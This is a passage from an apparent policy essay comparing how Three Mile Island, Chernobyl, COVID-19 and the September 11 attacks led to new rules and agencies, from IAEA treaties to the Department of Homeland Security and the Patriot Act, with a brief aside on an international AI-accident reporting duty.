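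On November 12 the NRC announced a rule that confines its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who check the agency's work, to novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) links the rule to the new deadlines. The rule partly agrees with Kemeny's panel, which said in 1979 that the committee should not have to review every application. But the panel also wanted the committee to choose its cases and to have more staff and a legal right to intervene in hearings. The 2026 announcement mentions neither the extra staff nor the legal right.

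Three Mile Island's owner is trying to restart the station's undamaged first reactor. The NRC kept that reactor shut until 1985. It then ran until September 2019, when it closed because cheap natural gas had made its power uncompetitive. Its license ran to 2034, according to Physics Today. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that owners are trying to revive three plants, and that cost was the main reason all three closed early. Technology companies have since agreed to pay a premium for electricity for their data centers, and the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three restarts. Microsoft is the customer at Three Mile Island, which its owner has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center.

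The NRC found in September 2026 that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Market conditions led to both the reactor's closure and its reopening, and neither decision required repealing the rules that followed the accident. The owner has to satisfy those rules again. In July, NRC officials held a public meeting about emergency preparedness for residents near the plant, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). The officials expect the plant to produce power by the middle of 2027.

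## Chernobyl and international rules

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radioactivity and changed rules mainly in the United States. Seven years later, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine spread fallout over much of Europe. Within five months, governments had begun signing two treaties that made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the hub for warnings and emergency help. The IAEA is a body in Vienna, linked to the United Nations, that promotes nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Neither treaty gave it power over any reactor, nor did a third treaty in 1994.

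### Two treaties in five months

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test at low power with several safety systems switched off. The Soviet design was unstable at low power, and the reactor had no full containment building to hold in the radioactive material that escaped. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people and later resettled another 210,000. The Soviet government told neighboring countries nothing until April 28, when workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation and the Swedish government demanded an explanation. Soviet experts first gave a full account in late August, at a meeting in Vienna.

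Authority fragmented at first because governments had no common limit for radioactive food, so each chose its own. West Germany's federal government advised a limit for radioactive iodine in milk 25 times as high as the one set by the state of Hesse. Authority then became more centralized. By the end of May, the European Community had agreed on common limits for imported food. West Germany created a federal environment ministry in June and passed a law in December that let the federal government set the limits for the whole country.

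The IAEA's governing board called for treaties in May, and government experts drafted them over four weeks that summer, with earlier IAEA guidelines to draw on. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) points out that the IAEA had published guidelines on mutual assistance in January 1984 and on reporting accidents in January 1985, but governments were not then willing to be bound by them. On September 26, 1986, a special session of the IAEA's members adopted the two treaties, and 51 countries signed within hours.

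The first treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to give warning when an accident has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then supply the information they need to protect people, including the probable cause, the make-up and height of the release, the weather forecast and its own measurements. The treaty covers any reactor but does not list nuclear weapons, so reporting a nuclear weapons accident is voluntary.

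The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, requires even less. A state that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. A state that asks for help directs it within its own territory. The IAEA passes on requests, but it coordinates the response only if the requesting state wants it to.

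Neither treaty contains penalties or makes a state pay for the damage its fallout causes. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins. No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl.

The warning duty also depends on the honesty of the state that had the accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia, a party to the convention, denied any accident. Because the levels in other countries were too low to harm anyone, Russia may not have broken the convention, whose wording leaves much up to the state concerned.

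### Why safety rules had to wait until 1994

Governments had turned down stronger international control before. In 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would run every phase of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA opened in 1957 with a statute that made its safety standards binding only on projects it assisted. Even on those projects, it never made an uninvited safety inspection, and in 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in its rules with "safety missions". Its weapons inspectors had much more authority because most countries had accepted them by treaty. Governments recognized early that diverted nuclear material threatened everybody, but they considered reactor safety a domestic matter.

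Chernobyl weakened that belief but did not end it. Washington gives several reasons why countries resisted an international standard. Those with strict regulators feared that it would be only as strict as the most lenient countries would accept, and that it would undermine their own rules. Reactor designs differed too much for one rulebook, and some countries short of energy preferred a risky reactor to none.

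Talks on a safety treaty began only after the Soviet bloc had collapsed and its aging reactors had begun to worry the West. *International convention on nuclear safety*, by IAEA staff members Jankowitsch and Flakus, traces the idea to a conference in September 1991. Experts from about 50 countries met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety without a vote in June 1994. The negotiation took under three years, so most of the eight years between Chernobyl and the convention passed before it began.

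In the negotiations over a nuclear safety treaty, countries with few or no reactors wanted mandatory controls carried out by the IAEA, while countries with large nuclear programs wanted incentives. The latter had more bargaining power because a treaty without them would have been pointless. At their second meeting, the experts settled on a convention with an "incentive character". This is the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership that Cihon and colleagues describe.

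The convention obliges each party to license and inspect its civilian power plants and to separate the regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power. Parties do not have to adopt the IAEA's standards. Each party reports on how it has met its obligations, and the parties meet at least every three years to question one another about their reports. NTI, a nonprofit group that works on nuclear security, notes that the treaty has no provisions for verification. The parties are supposed to discuss disputes at a meeting rather than take them to court. The drafters expected governments to keep their promises to avoid looking careless in front of their peers.

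It is hard to tell how well the reviews work, since a government that improves a plant before a review might have done so anyway. The clause on unsafe reactors shows how far the drafters compromised. A country that cannot upgrade such a reactor should close it "as soon as practically possible", but may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account. Some governments had argued that they could not afford closures. Armenia had shut its Soviet-built Medzamor plant in 1989 over safety concerns, and reopened it in 1995 because it was desperate for electricity.

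Financial aid and the prospect of EU membership closed more reactors than peer review did. Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, after rich countries promised financial help. The European Union made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agree to close eight Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining. It could do this because those countries badly wanted to join.

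The treaty has also been difficult to strengthen. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required owners to upgrade old reactors to limit the damage from a severe accident. The United States and others opposed it. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reports that the parties instead chose a joint declaration, which was not legally binding and needed no ratification. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports 98 parties, so any tightening now has to satisfy many more governments than the original text did.

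### The operators' own body

Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on May 15, 1989, before the safety treaty was adopted. It had regional centers in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. WANO modeled many of its programs on INPO, the American utilities' institute, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Members share reports of mishaps and send experienced staff to review one another's plants, starting with the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. WANO now has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors.

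WANO brought together nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War five years before governments agreed on safety rules, probably because it asked no government to give up anything. It is weaker than INPO because no worldwide regulator or insurer backs it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member. After the accident there, WANO set up a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries and decided to review each plant every four years instead of about every six.

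### The Pandemic Agreement

The treaty prompted by COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people, has taken much longer. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but its members did not agree to negotiate until December 2021. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. It will be legally binding on countries that ratify it, but as of December 2026 none can, because it cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

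The annex is meant to get countries to quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new viruses and bacteria in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Manufacturers that take part would set aside 20 percent of their output in a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation. Many poorer countries see this exchange as the main purpose of the agreement, because rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Countries with large drug industries worry about what it will cost their companies.

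The members planned to adopt the annex in May 2026 but did not. In June WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish what the world had started. By September the negotiators still had not agreed on basic terms such as which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom its advisory group would report to, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November France's ambassador for global health joined the leadership of the talks, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). At the end of that month's round the members recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The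 United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

Even a completed agreement would give WHO little control. Under its text, WHO gets no authority to change national laws or order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

Before COVID-19, the world already had a medical equivalent of the nuclear warning treaty. Since 2007 the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised after the 2003 SARS outbreak, have required governments to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The deadline starts only after the assessment, so the rule helps little if a country is slow to assess an outbreak. China was bound by the regulations when the first COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan, but WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019 from a notice on the website of the city's health commission, and had to ask the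 government for details.

### Five conditions for an agreement

*When have warning shots led to international agreements*, an essay in the AI geopolitics newsletter The Option Space, compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It concludes that a treaty is more likely when five conditions are already in place.

| Condition | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attribution | Yes, to one reactor within days | Disputed between an animal source and a laboratory |
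| Harm across borders | Yes, in much of Europe | Yes, worldwide |
| An existing body | The IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | WHO, which the United States left during the talks |
| Aligned interests | On warnings and aid, but not on safety controls | On research, but not on sharing vaccines |
| Ready solutions | IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Only for influenza, in a WHO framework from 2011 |

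The fact that the IAEA already existed probably mattered most for speed. The essay argues that the alternatives in 1986 were poor because vetoes could block the UN Security Council, and the OECD, a group of mostly Western economies, did not include the Soviet Union. Chatham House, a British think tank, also credits the IAEA with providing a venue. But a venue alone is not enough, since the WHO was one too, with nearly every country as a member and experience producing a tobacco treaty.

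The dispute over the origin of COVID-19, which the essay treats as a notable barrier to cooperation, badly damaged relations between the United States and China. But the annex is stuck on who gets vaccines and who pays for them, and proof of where the virus came from would not settle that.

Countries' interests explain more if we consider exactly what they are being asked to agree on. After Chernobyl, the attribution, the fallout and the international agency were the same for warnings as for reactor safety. Governments agreed on warnings in five months, but on reactor safety they would accept only peer review, eight years later. Issuing a warning causes a government some embarrassment, whereas an international inspector with real powers could close its power stations. The conditions therefore predict whether countries will sign an agreement better than they predict how much authority countries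 will hand over.

Four disasters are also too few to test five conditions, because almost any outcome can be explained by pointing to a missing condition. The essay presents the conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model. Fukushima gives them some support. It had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its source was obvious, and the IAEA already existed. But it did far less harm to other countries, and it led only to a non-binding action plan.

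According to the essay, international rules for AI would face problems with attribution, institutions and aligned interests. People may not be able to tell whether a failure came from the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. No international body has both the technical expertise and the standing to bring rival powers together, and those powers may prefer to compete. These problems do not rule out a modest treaty. Both sides of the Cold War joined the 1986 convention on warnings, which required them to report a reactor failure but not to agree on its cause. A similar duty to report AI accidents would be the easiest for governments to accept.

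## The September 11 attacks and the Department of Homeland Security

The treaties that followed Chernobyl left each government in charge of its own reactors. After al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, the United States reorganized its own government on a scale it had not tried since 1947. Congress merged 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and later put a director over the intelligence agencies. But the FBI and the CIA, which had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers, stayed out of the department, and dozens of congressional committees kept oversight of the agencies that joined it. Congress granted the broadest new powers in the first ten weeks, almost without opposition, and most of them are still law.

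### From a White House office to a department

On October 8, 2001, President George W. Bush created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House and appointed Tom Ridge, until then the governor of Pennsylvania, to lead its staff of about fifty professionals. Ridge could advise on other agencies' budgets but could not set them. That month the FBI asked for $1.5 billion in emergency counterterrorism money, and the White House budget office cut the request to $531 million.

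The figures come from Perrow (2006), an essay by a sociologist who had earlier studied Three Mile Island. *The Disaster after 9/11* uses a scheme by the political scientist Charles Wise to set out the government's options. The president could coordinate agencies through an office created by executive order. Congress could instead establish such an office in law, which would give legislators some influence over it. Or Congress could create a department, with a secretary confirmed by the Senate and a budget written by Congress. Bush wanted an office created by executive order, the option that gave Congress the least power.

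According to a paper from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, administration spokesmen argued that Ridge had all the authority he needed because he met the president several times a day. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, warned that if Ridge answered to Congress, "a committee of 535 people" would run the war on terrorism. But Ridge complained that he had to clear everything with the president's chief of staff. In the spring of 2002, he angered senators of both parties by declining to testify to them formally.

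By then Senator Joseph Lieberman, the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2000, had a popular bill for a new department. On June 6, 2002, Bush proposed a larger one in a televised speech. A handful of aides had drafted the plan in secret, and most of the cabinet secretaries who stood to lose agencies heard about it only shortly before the speech. Richard Clarke, who had run counterterrorism in the White House, later said, in an account Perrow repeats, that Bush was going to get an unmanageable department in any case and did not want the main law responding to the attacks to carry Lieberman's name as well.

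Early in 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency, but few people paid attention. The attacks opened what Kingdon calls a policy window for the proposal.

The bill then stalled for months over a labor dispute that had little to do with terrorism. Bush wanted to exempt the department's staff from many civil service and union rules, and Senate Democrats refused. Republicans used the delay against them in the November elections, most famously in Georgia, where they unseated Senator Max Cleland, who had lost three limbs in Vietnam. The Senate passed the bill two weeks after the elections. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002, and the department took over most of its agencies on March 1, 2003.

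The merger moved about 180,000 employees and 650 separate computer systems. It included the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service, the immigration service, the new airport screeners, FEMA and a laboratory on Plum Island, New York, that studies animal diseases. Ridge's headquarters was in a Navy building, where some offices had no telephones for weeks. The announced budget was $40 billion, but about a third was for other departments, such as the Pentagon, and much of the rest was money the agencies already had.

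The FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, stayed outside the Department of Homeland Security. Perrow, citing the political scientist Amy Zegart, explains that foreign affairs agencies answer mainly to the president, who did not want to share them. The department got one FBI office, which dealt with threats to infrastructure and computer networks. The administration said 795 of the FBI's cybersecurity staff would transfer, but only 22 did. The rest preferred to stay at an agency with higher status and more reliable funding.

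The government therefore moved the agencies with the least political power into the Department of Homeland Security. These included the animal disease laboratory but not the CIA, even though the public and Congress mostly blamed intelligence failures for the attacks.

### Why a merger suited the president

The White House justified the department as a way to improve coordination. In its June 2002 proposal, it said that more than a hundred government organizations had some responsibility for homeland security and no one was accountable for all of it. The 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry that reported in July 2004, described a similar problem across the whole government. It called this the "absence of a quarterback", according to a retrospective in the trade publication HSToday.

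Bush compared his plan to the 1947 law that put the armed services under one secretary of defense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in 2002 that 55 years after that merger, the secretary's office was bloated and still supervised the services weakly. The record partly supports Cato. The services were still rivals in the Iran hostage mission 33 years after the merger, and Congress had to pass another major reform in 1986.

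*Crisis Bureaucracy*, a 2006 article by the Stanford scholars Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, offers a more cynical account. It accepts that Bush changed sides partly to avoid losing a big legislative fight. That explains why he proposed a department, but not why his was so much larger than anyone else's. The article explains the size by the effect of a merger on "legacy mandates", the jobs that agencies had before it. The Coast Guard, for example, polices fishing and responds to oil spills as well as guarding ports. If a president gives such an agency new security duties and no new money, it has to do less of its old work. A president who wants lighter environmental regulation can therefore weaken it somewhat without asking Congress to repeal any of it.

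Cohen and colleagues rely partly on circumstantial evidence. The administration pushed for the largest possible department although some of its own aides had warned that such a large merger carried security risks. Legislators and employees saw at the time that the agencies' older work would suffer. Bush promised that the merger would cost nothing extra, and his aides considered adding the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The three scholars find these choices hard to explain unless the White House wanted to weaken the agencies' older work, but they leave it to historians to settle how deliberate this was. They see the same ambition in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Carter's Energy Department, which also mixed domestic and security functions.

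The Coast Guard's shift toward security after the attacks is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. In Pittsburgh, security rose from a tenth of its activity to half. Nationally, its work against drug smuggling fell by 60 percent and its time spent on fisheries by 38 percent. Cuéllar recounts in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that a bipartisan group of legislators foresaw this shift and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. But Perrow dates the declines from the attacks, and the Coast Guard stayed in the Transportation Department for another year and a half. It would have moved ships to the harbors whether or not it joined the new department. Its budget also grew considerably in the following years, and Congress included a section in the 2002 act to protect its older missions.

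The point about the nuclear regulator is also weaker than it looks, since reactors are plausible targets for terrorists. Almost any president would promise no extra cost to get a merger past fiscal conservatives. The theory is best at explaining why nobody in the White House worked very hard to keep unrelated functions out of the department, but it goes beyond the evidence in claiming there was a plan to starve those functions of resources.

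Perrow, by contrast, sees Congress as the clear winner, because it proposed the department and controls the budget. He also reports a colleague's objection that Congress mostly kept the control it already had, while the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies gained surveillance powers with little supervision. The objection is sound, because those agencies were outside the department and did not report to its new secretary.

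### Congress keeps its committees

The Gilmore Commission, which had studied terrorism for the government since 1999, recommended that each house of Congress create one strong committee to oversee the subject. Its members understood that dozens of overseers would prevent unified control of a single department. The 9/11 Commission repeated the advice in 2004, when the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. In its first year, the department gave more than 1,300 briefings on Capitol Hill, and Ridge and his senior staff testified 160 times.

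Both houses eventually created a homeland security committee, but the existing committee chairmen made sure they lost little authority to it. When the House debated the change, the chairman of its Rules Committee, who was promoting it, joked that he would be "dining alone". One Republican supporter of reform complained that the wording removed all the new committee's authority. By 2021, according to Brookings, more than a hundred committees and subcommittees had some jurisdiction over the department, and consolidating that oversight was the only 9/11 Commission recommendation that had not been carried out.

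Perrow is scathing about almost everything else, but he hesitates to condemn the congressional committees. They are close to the voters, and a committee that oversees the Coast Guard can complain that the agency is short of money when the agency itself can't. He finds it hard to tell a chairman who is protecting his committee's jurisdiction from one who is representing his constituents.

The grants to local police and fire departments are a less flattering example. The Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed in October 2001, set a formula that divided 40 percent of the money equally among the states. The administration distributed the other 60 percent by population, not by risk. Wyoming got $61 a person, New York $25 and California $14. The House and the White House tried to change the formula, but senators from small states stopped them. In December 2004 the department bypassed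 the Senate by giving more to cities, and New York City's grant rose from $47 million to $208 million.

### The intelligence agencies get a director

The Homeland Security Act made the department responsible for combining intelligence about threats inside the country. Two months after signing it, before the department opened, Bush announced that a new center for this work would report to the director of the CIA. The department could ask for information but had no assurance of getting it. State and federal officials told investigators they had learned of some national terrorism alerts from CNN.

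The 9/11 Commission wanted a national intelligence director with control over the budgets and senior appointments of all fifteen intelligence agencies. Thirteen major studies in the previous decade had recommended reorganizing the intelligence system, usually under firmer central control, but none had led to much change. The Pentagon controlled most of the money and opposed the change again in 2004, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee took its side. Public pressure, much of it from victims' families, persuaded Bush to make the chairman drop his opposition. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, 2004.

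In return, the chairman had won a provision that the new Director of National Intelligence may not override the legal responsibilities of the cabinet secretaries who run the agencies. The secretary of defense runs most of those agencies. Senator Robert Byrd, one of two senators who voted against the bill, objected that the Senate had 24 hours to read the final text and that the law let the director avoid independent audits. By October 2005 Perrow judged that the first director, John Negroponte, was not acting like someone in charge, and that the Pentagon, CIA and FBI would keep much of their autonomy.

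Later events mostly confirmed this. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the third director of national intelligence, tried to choose the senior American intelligence officer in some foreign capitals, a right that had always belonged to the CIA. The White House sided with the CIA, and Blair left the job the following year.

Thomas Hammond, another political scientist whom Perrow cites, suggests that officials had reasons besides self-interest to resist reorganization. A structure that is good for collecting intelligence may be poor at distributing it. If the government acts quickly on a tip, it may lose the source and never find the other plotters. A structure built to watch hostile states does not suit tracking a loose network of terrorists, and the country faces both. If no design is clearly better than the existing one, officials who resist a reorganization may be right.

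### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA was an independent agency in the 1990s and had a good reputation under its director, James Lee Witt. Witt opposed putting it into the new department, as did scholars at Brookings, who predicted in 2002 that a merged FEMA would get better at responding to terrorism and worse at responding to natural disasters. The House majority leader tried to write FEMA's traditional role into the law, but the White House objected.

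After the merger, experienced staff left FEMA, and political appointees with little background in disasters held senior posts. In July 2005 the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work and would only respond to disasters. Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana and Mississippi on August 29. It killed well over a thousand people, and tens of thousands waited for days in New Orleans for food, water and buses. Chertoff did not name a federal official to lead the response until the day after landfall.

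It is hard to say how much of this was due to the merger. Perrow thinks it "seems plausible" that the merger, the emphasis on terrorism and White House neglect account for much of the failure. But the levees, which the Army Corps of Engineers had built, were not FEMA's responsibility, and the city and state made serious mistakes of their own. FEMA had also performed badly as an independent agency, notably after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Still, the 2002 prediction was specific and came before the failure, so it counts for more than later explanations.

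Congress repaired part of the damage to FEMA only in October 2006, thirteen months after Hurricane Katrina. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act kept FEMA in the department but made it a distinct body whose functions the secretary may not reassign. The act also returned preparedness work to FEMA, required its head to have emergency management experience, and allowed that person to advise the president directly during a disaster.

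The same hurricane led to a dispute between Washington and the states over control of troops. Bush asked Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, to put her National Guard troops under federal command, and she refused. In 2006 Congress made it easier for a president to use troops after a disaster without a governor's consent. All fifty governors objected, and Congress repealed the change in January 2008. Few emergency powers have been repealed so quickly, probably because the governors who had lost authority were few, well organized and from both parties.

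The merger may have benefited FEMA by reducing congressional influence over its disaster spending. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, compared disaster spending across states between the merger and Katrina. States with members on FEMA's oversight committees had received more money before the merger, but not after it. The study attributes this change to added bureaucracy and overlapping oversight, which diluted each committee's influence. States that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations. The finding is only suggestive because the period was about two years.

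### Laws written in ten weeks

Three days after the attacks, Congress authorized the president to use military force against those he determined had planned, committed or aided them, or had harbored the people who did. Representative Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote against it in either house. The law has no end date and names no enemy or country. Goldsmith (2026) writes in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* that many members thought they were authorizing force only against groups with a real connection to September 11. Congress had rejected a White House draft that would have covered future terrorism in general.

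Presidents gradually gained much of the authority Congress had refused them. They applied the law to al-Qaeda's affiliates in countries such as Yemen and Somalia, and from 2014 to the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001 and had broken with al-Qaeda. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) lists the organizations that had formed since the law passed. The legal scholar Vladeck points out that Congress never amended the law and so acquiesced in a large shift of war powers to the president.

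Experts disagree about what repealing the law would achieve. *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) argues that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable reading to fight without end. Goldsmith thinks it matters less than it did, because the United States now holds few detainees, some of the groups targeted under it have declined, and presidents have developed theories under which the Constitution lets them use force without Congress. Congress has also approved the fighting in other ways. If Goldsmith is right, presidents would keep using force after a repeal, which fits Higgs's argument that people get used to emergency powers. Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war with Iraq in December 2025, but by then the administration no longer depended on them.

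The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks. When the House took up its version on October 12, 2001, Representative Peter DeFazio held up the bill and said, "This is still warm" (Molloy, 2026, *The Patriot Act Turns 25*). He asked for a weekend to read it, but the House passed it that day. The Senate passed the final version 98 to 1. The act widened the government's access to communications and business records and made it easier for criminal investigators and intelligence officers to share information.

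Unlike the authorization of force, the Patriot Act had sunset clauses, under which sixteen of its surveillance sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. The two that remained temporary were section 206, which allows wiretaps that follow a suspect from one telephone to another, and section 215, on business records. A power from the 2004 intelligence act, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group, had the same expiry date.

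Liu (2021) lists the renewals in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, a report for Congress. Congress extended the provisions to February 2006, then to the end of 2009, then to dates in 2010, 2011 and 2015. Some extensions lasted only weeks or months. For more than a decade, the sunsets led to regular debates, but critics of the provisions won very few of them.

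Before 2001 the FBI could demand only four kinds of business record, such as those of hotels and car rental companies, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person whose records it sought was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things" relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the NSA used section 215 to collect the records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection.

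The deadline then mattered a great deal, because opponents could end the provisions by refusing to act. The three provisions lapsed on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress restored them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The provisions expired again on March 15, 2020. The two houses could not agree on another renewal that year, and President Trump threatened a veto. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired. The government can still use them in investigations that began before they expired.

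King (2026), in *Patriot Act turns 25*, reports opposing views of what remains of the act. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told her that the power of mass surveillance was "clearer than ever". The Justice Department's head of national security replied that the act mostly gave intelligence investigators tools that criminal investigators already had, and that it has proved useful far beyond terrorism. Critics worry about this wider use. Yousef (2026), in *A little-known Patriot Act provision lets the government probe Americans' finances*, reports growing evidence that officials are using counterterrorism methods in domestic cases.

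Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which sometimes include Americans' messages. It also came with a sunset clause and expired on June 12, 2026. In October, the Justice Department was still asking Congress to renew it.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was created on November 19, 2001. Airlines had previously hired private companies to screen passengers, and these companies paid low wages and lost staff quickly. Congress made screening a federal job and gave the new agency a year to hire tens of thousands of employees. The law moved authority over screening from companies to the government and had no sunset clause. Airports could later apply to use private screeners under TSA supervision, but only about twenty use them.

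TSA's record shows that small rules can last as well as large ones. In December 2001 a man tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami, and in 2006 the agency made nearly all passengers take their shoes off. It kept the requirement until July 2025, although other countries had done without it and scanners had improved long before. In a 2015 test, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. TSA's acting head was replaced, but the agency kept its structure.

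| Measure | Time after the attacks | End date in the law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of force | 3 days to pass | None | In force, unchanged |
| Patriot Act, fourteen surveillance sections | 45 days | End of 2005 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Patriot Act, sections 206 and 215 | 45 days | End of 2005, then extended | Lapsed in March 2020, except for older cases |
| TSA | 10 weeks | None | In force, now part of DHS |
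| Homeland Security Act | 14 months | None | In force, amended in 2006 for FEMA |
| Director of National Intelligence | 39 months | None | In force |

Congress passed the first of these with one dissenting vote and spent months fighting over the last two. The early unity fits what Staw and colleagues predicted about outside enemies, and the later fights fit what 't Hart and colleagues predicted about time. But how quickly Congress passed a law did not determine how long it lasted. Congress wrote sections 206 and 215 as hastily as the rest of the Patriot Act, and they expired because Congress had to vote to renew them and did not.

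### What merging improved

The strongest argument for the department is what it changed at the border. Before 2003, a traveler arriving at an American airport might meet an immigration inspector from the Justice Department, a customs inspector from the Treasury and a plant and animal inspector from the Agriculture Department. The merger put them into one agency, Customs and Border Protection, with one chain of command. Perrow, writing in 2006, acknowledged that border and airline security had improved. He argued that the government could have made those changes without a merger, which is true in principle, but the three departments had tried for decades without success. He also mentioned an exercise program that moved from the Justice Department and ran 300 good drills a year.

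Other assessments are more favorable. The Partnership for Public Service's *Management Lessons of 9/11* (2011), written with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, calls the creation of the department and the intelligence director's office two of the most significant reorganizations in decades. FCW's *The creation of DHS and ODNI* (2011) sums up its verdict as generally positive but with many cautions about management. Stier's *The Forgotten Lessons of 9/11* (2026) credits the reforms with better intelligence sharing and with new bodies such as CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. These are not really separate opinions, since Stier runs the Partnership, and Booz Allen does a lot of paid consulting for the agencies concerned.

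GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, has been harsher. It put the merger on its list of high-risk government programs in January 2003, before the department opened, and published more than 200 critical reports on homeland security in the three years after the attacks. Its head warned that private mergers take five to seven years to work and that public ones are harder. By that standard, Perrow judged the department too early, three years after it opened. But GAO still had parts of the department's management on the list in 2025, 22 years after adding the merger.

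Nobody has been able to show whether the merger made Americans safer. The absence of an attack on the same scale since 2001 is weak evidence that it did, because large attacks were also very rare before then and other changes could also explain it. In the same years, spending on security rose steeply, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, the FBI moved thousands of agents to terrorism, and American forces drove al-Qaeda's leaders into hiding. A fair test would need a similar country that increased its security spending without merging its agencies. Britain comes closest. It set up a joint center for analyzing terrorist threats in 2003 and left its agencies in their own departments, but it faced a different threat, with bombers who had grown up in the country.

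The FBI is a comparison case within the United States. It remained the lead agency for domestic counterterrorism and changed considerably without being merged into another agency. This suggests that pressure and money can achieve much of what a merger is meant to achieve. But this is one case, and the FBI had higher status than the immigration service.

The department's purpose has also changed. *The Changing Face of the Department of Homeland Security* (Rosenzweig, 2026) describes a shift from hunting al-Qaeda to hunting immigrants. In July 2025 Congress approved about $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement, most of it for the department. Legislators in 2002 argued at length about fisheries and union rules, but they could not have known what a later president would do with a single department that held most of the government's border and immigration officers.

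Critics on both sides now want to take the department apart or start again. Jeh Johnson, who led it under President Obama, calls it outdated and "flawed from the start" in *Homeland Security 25 Years Later* (2026). Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan that conservative groups wrote for the next Republican president, proposed moving FEMA, the Coast Guard and CISA to other departments and building a new department around immigration. Either change would require an act of Congress, and the bill would have to pass through many of the committees that originally defended their shares of the department.

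## Deepwater Horizon and the splitting of a regulator

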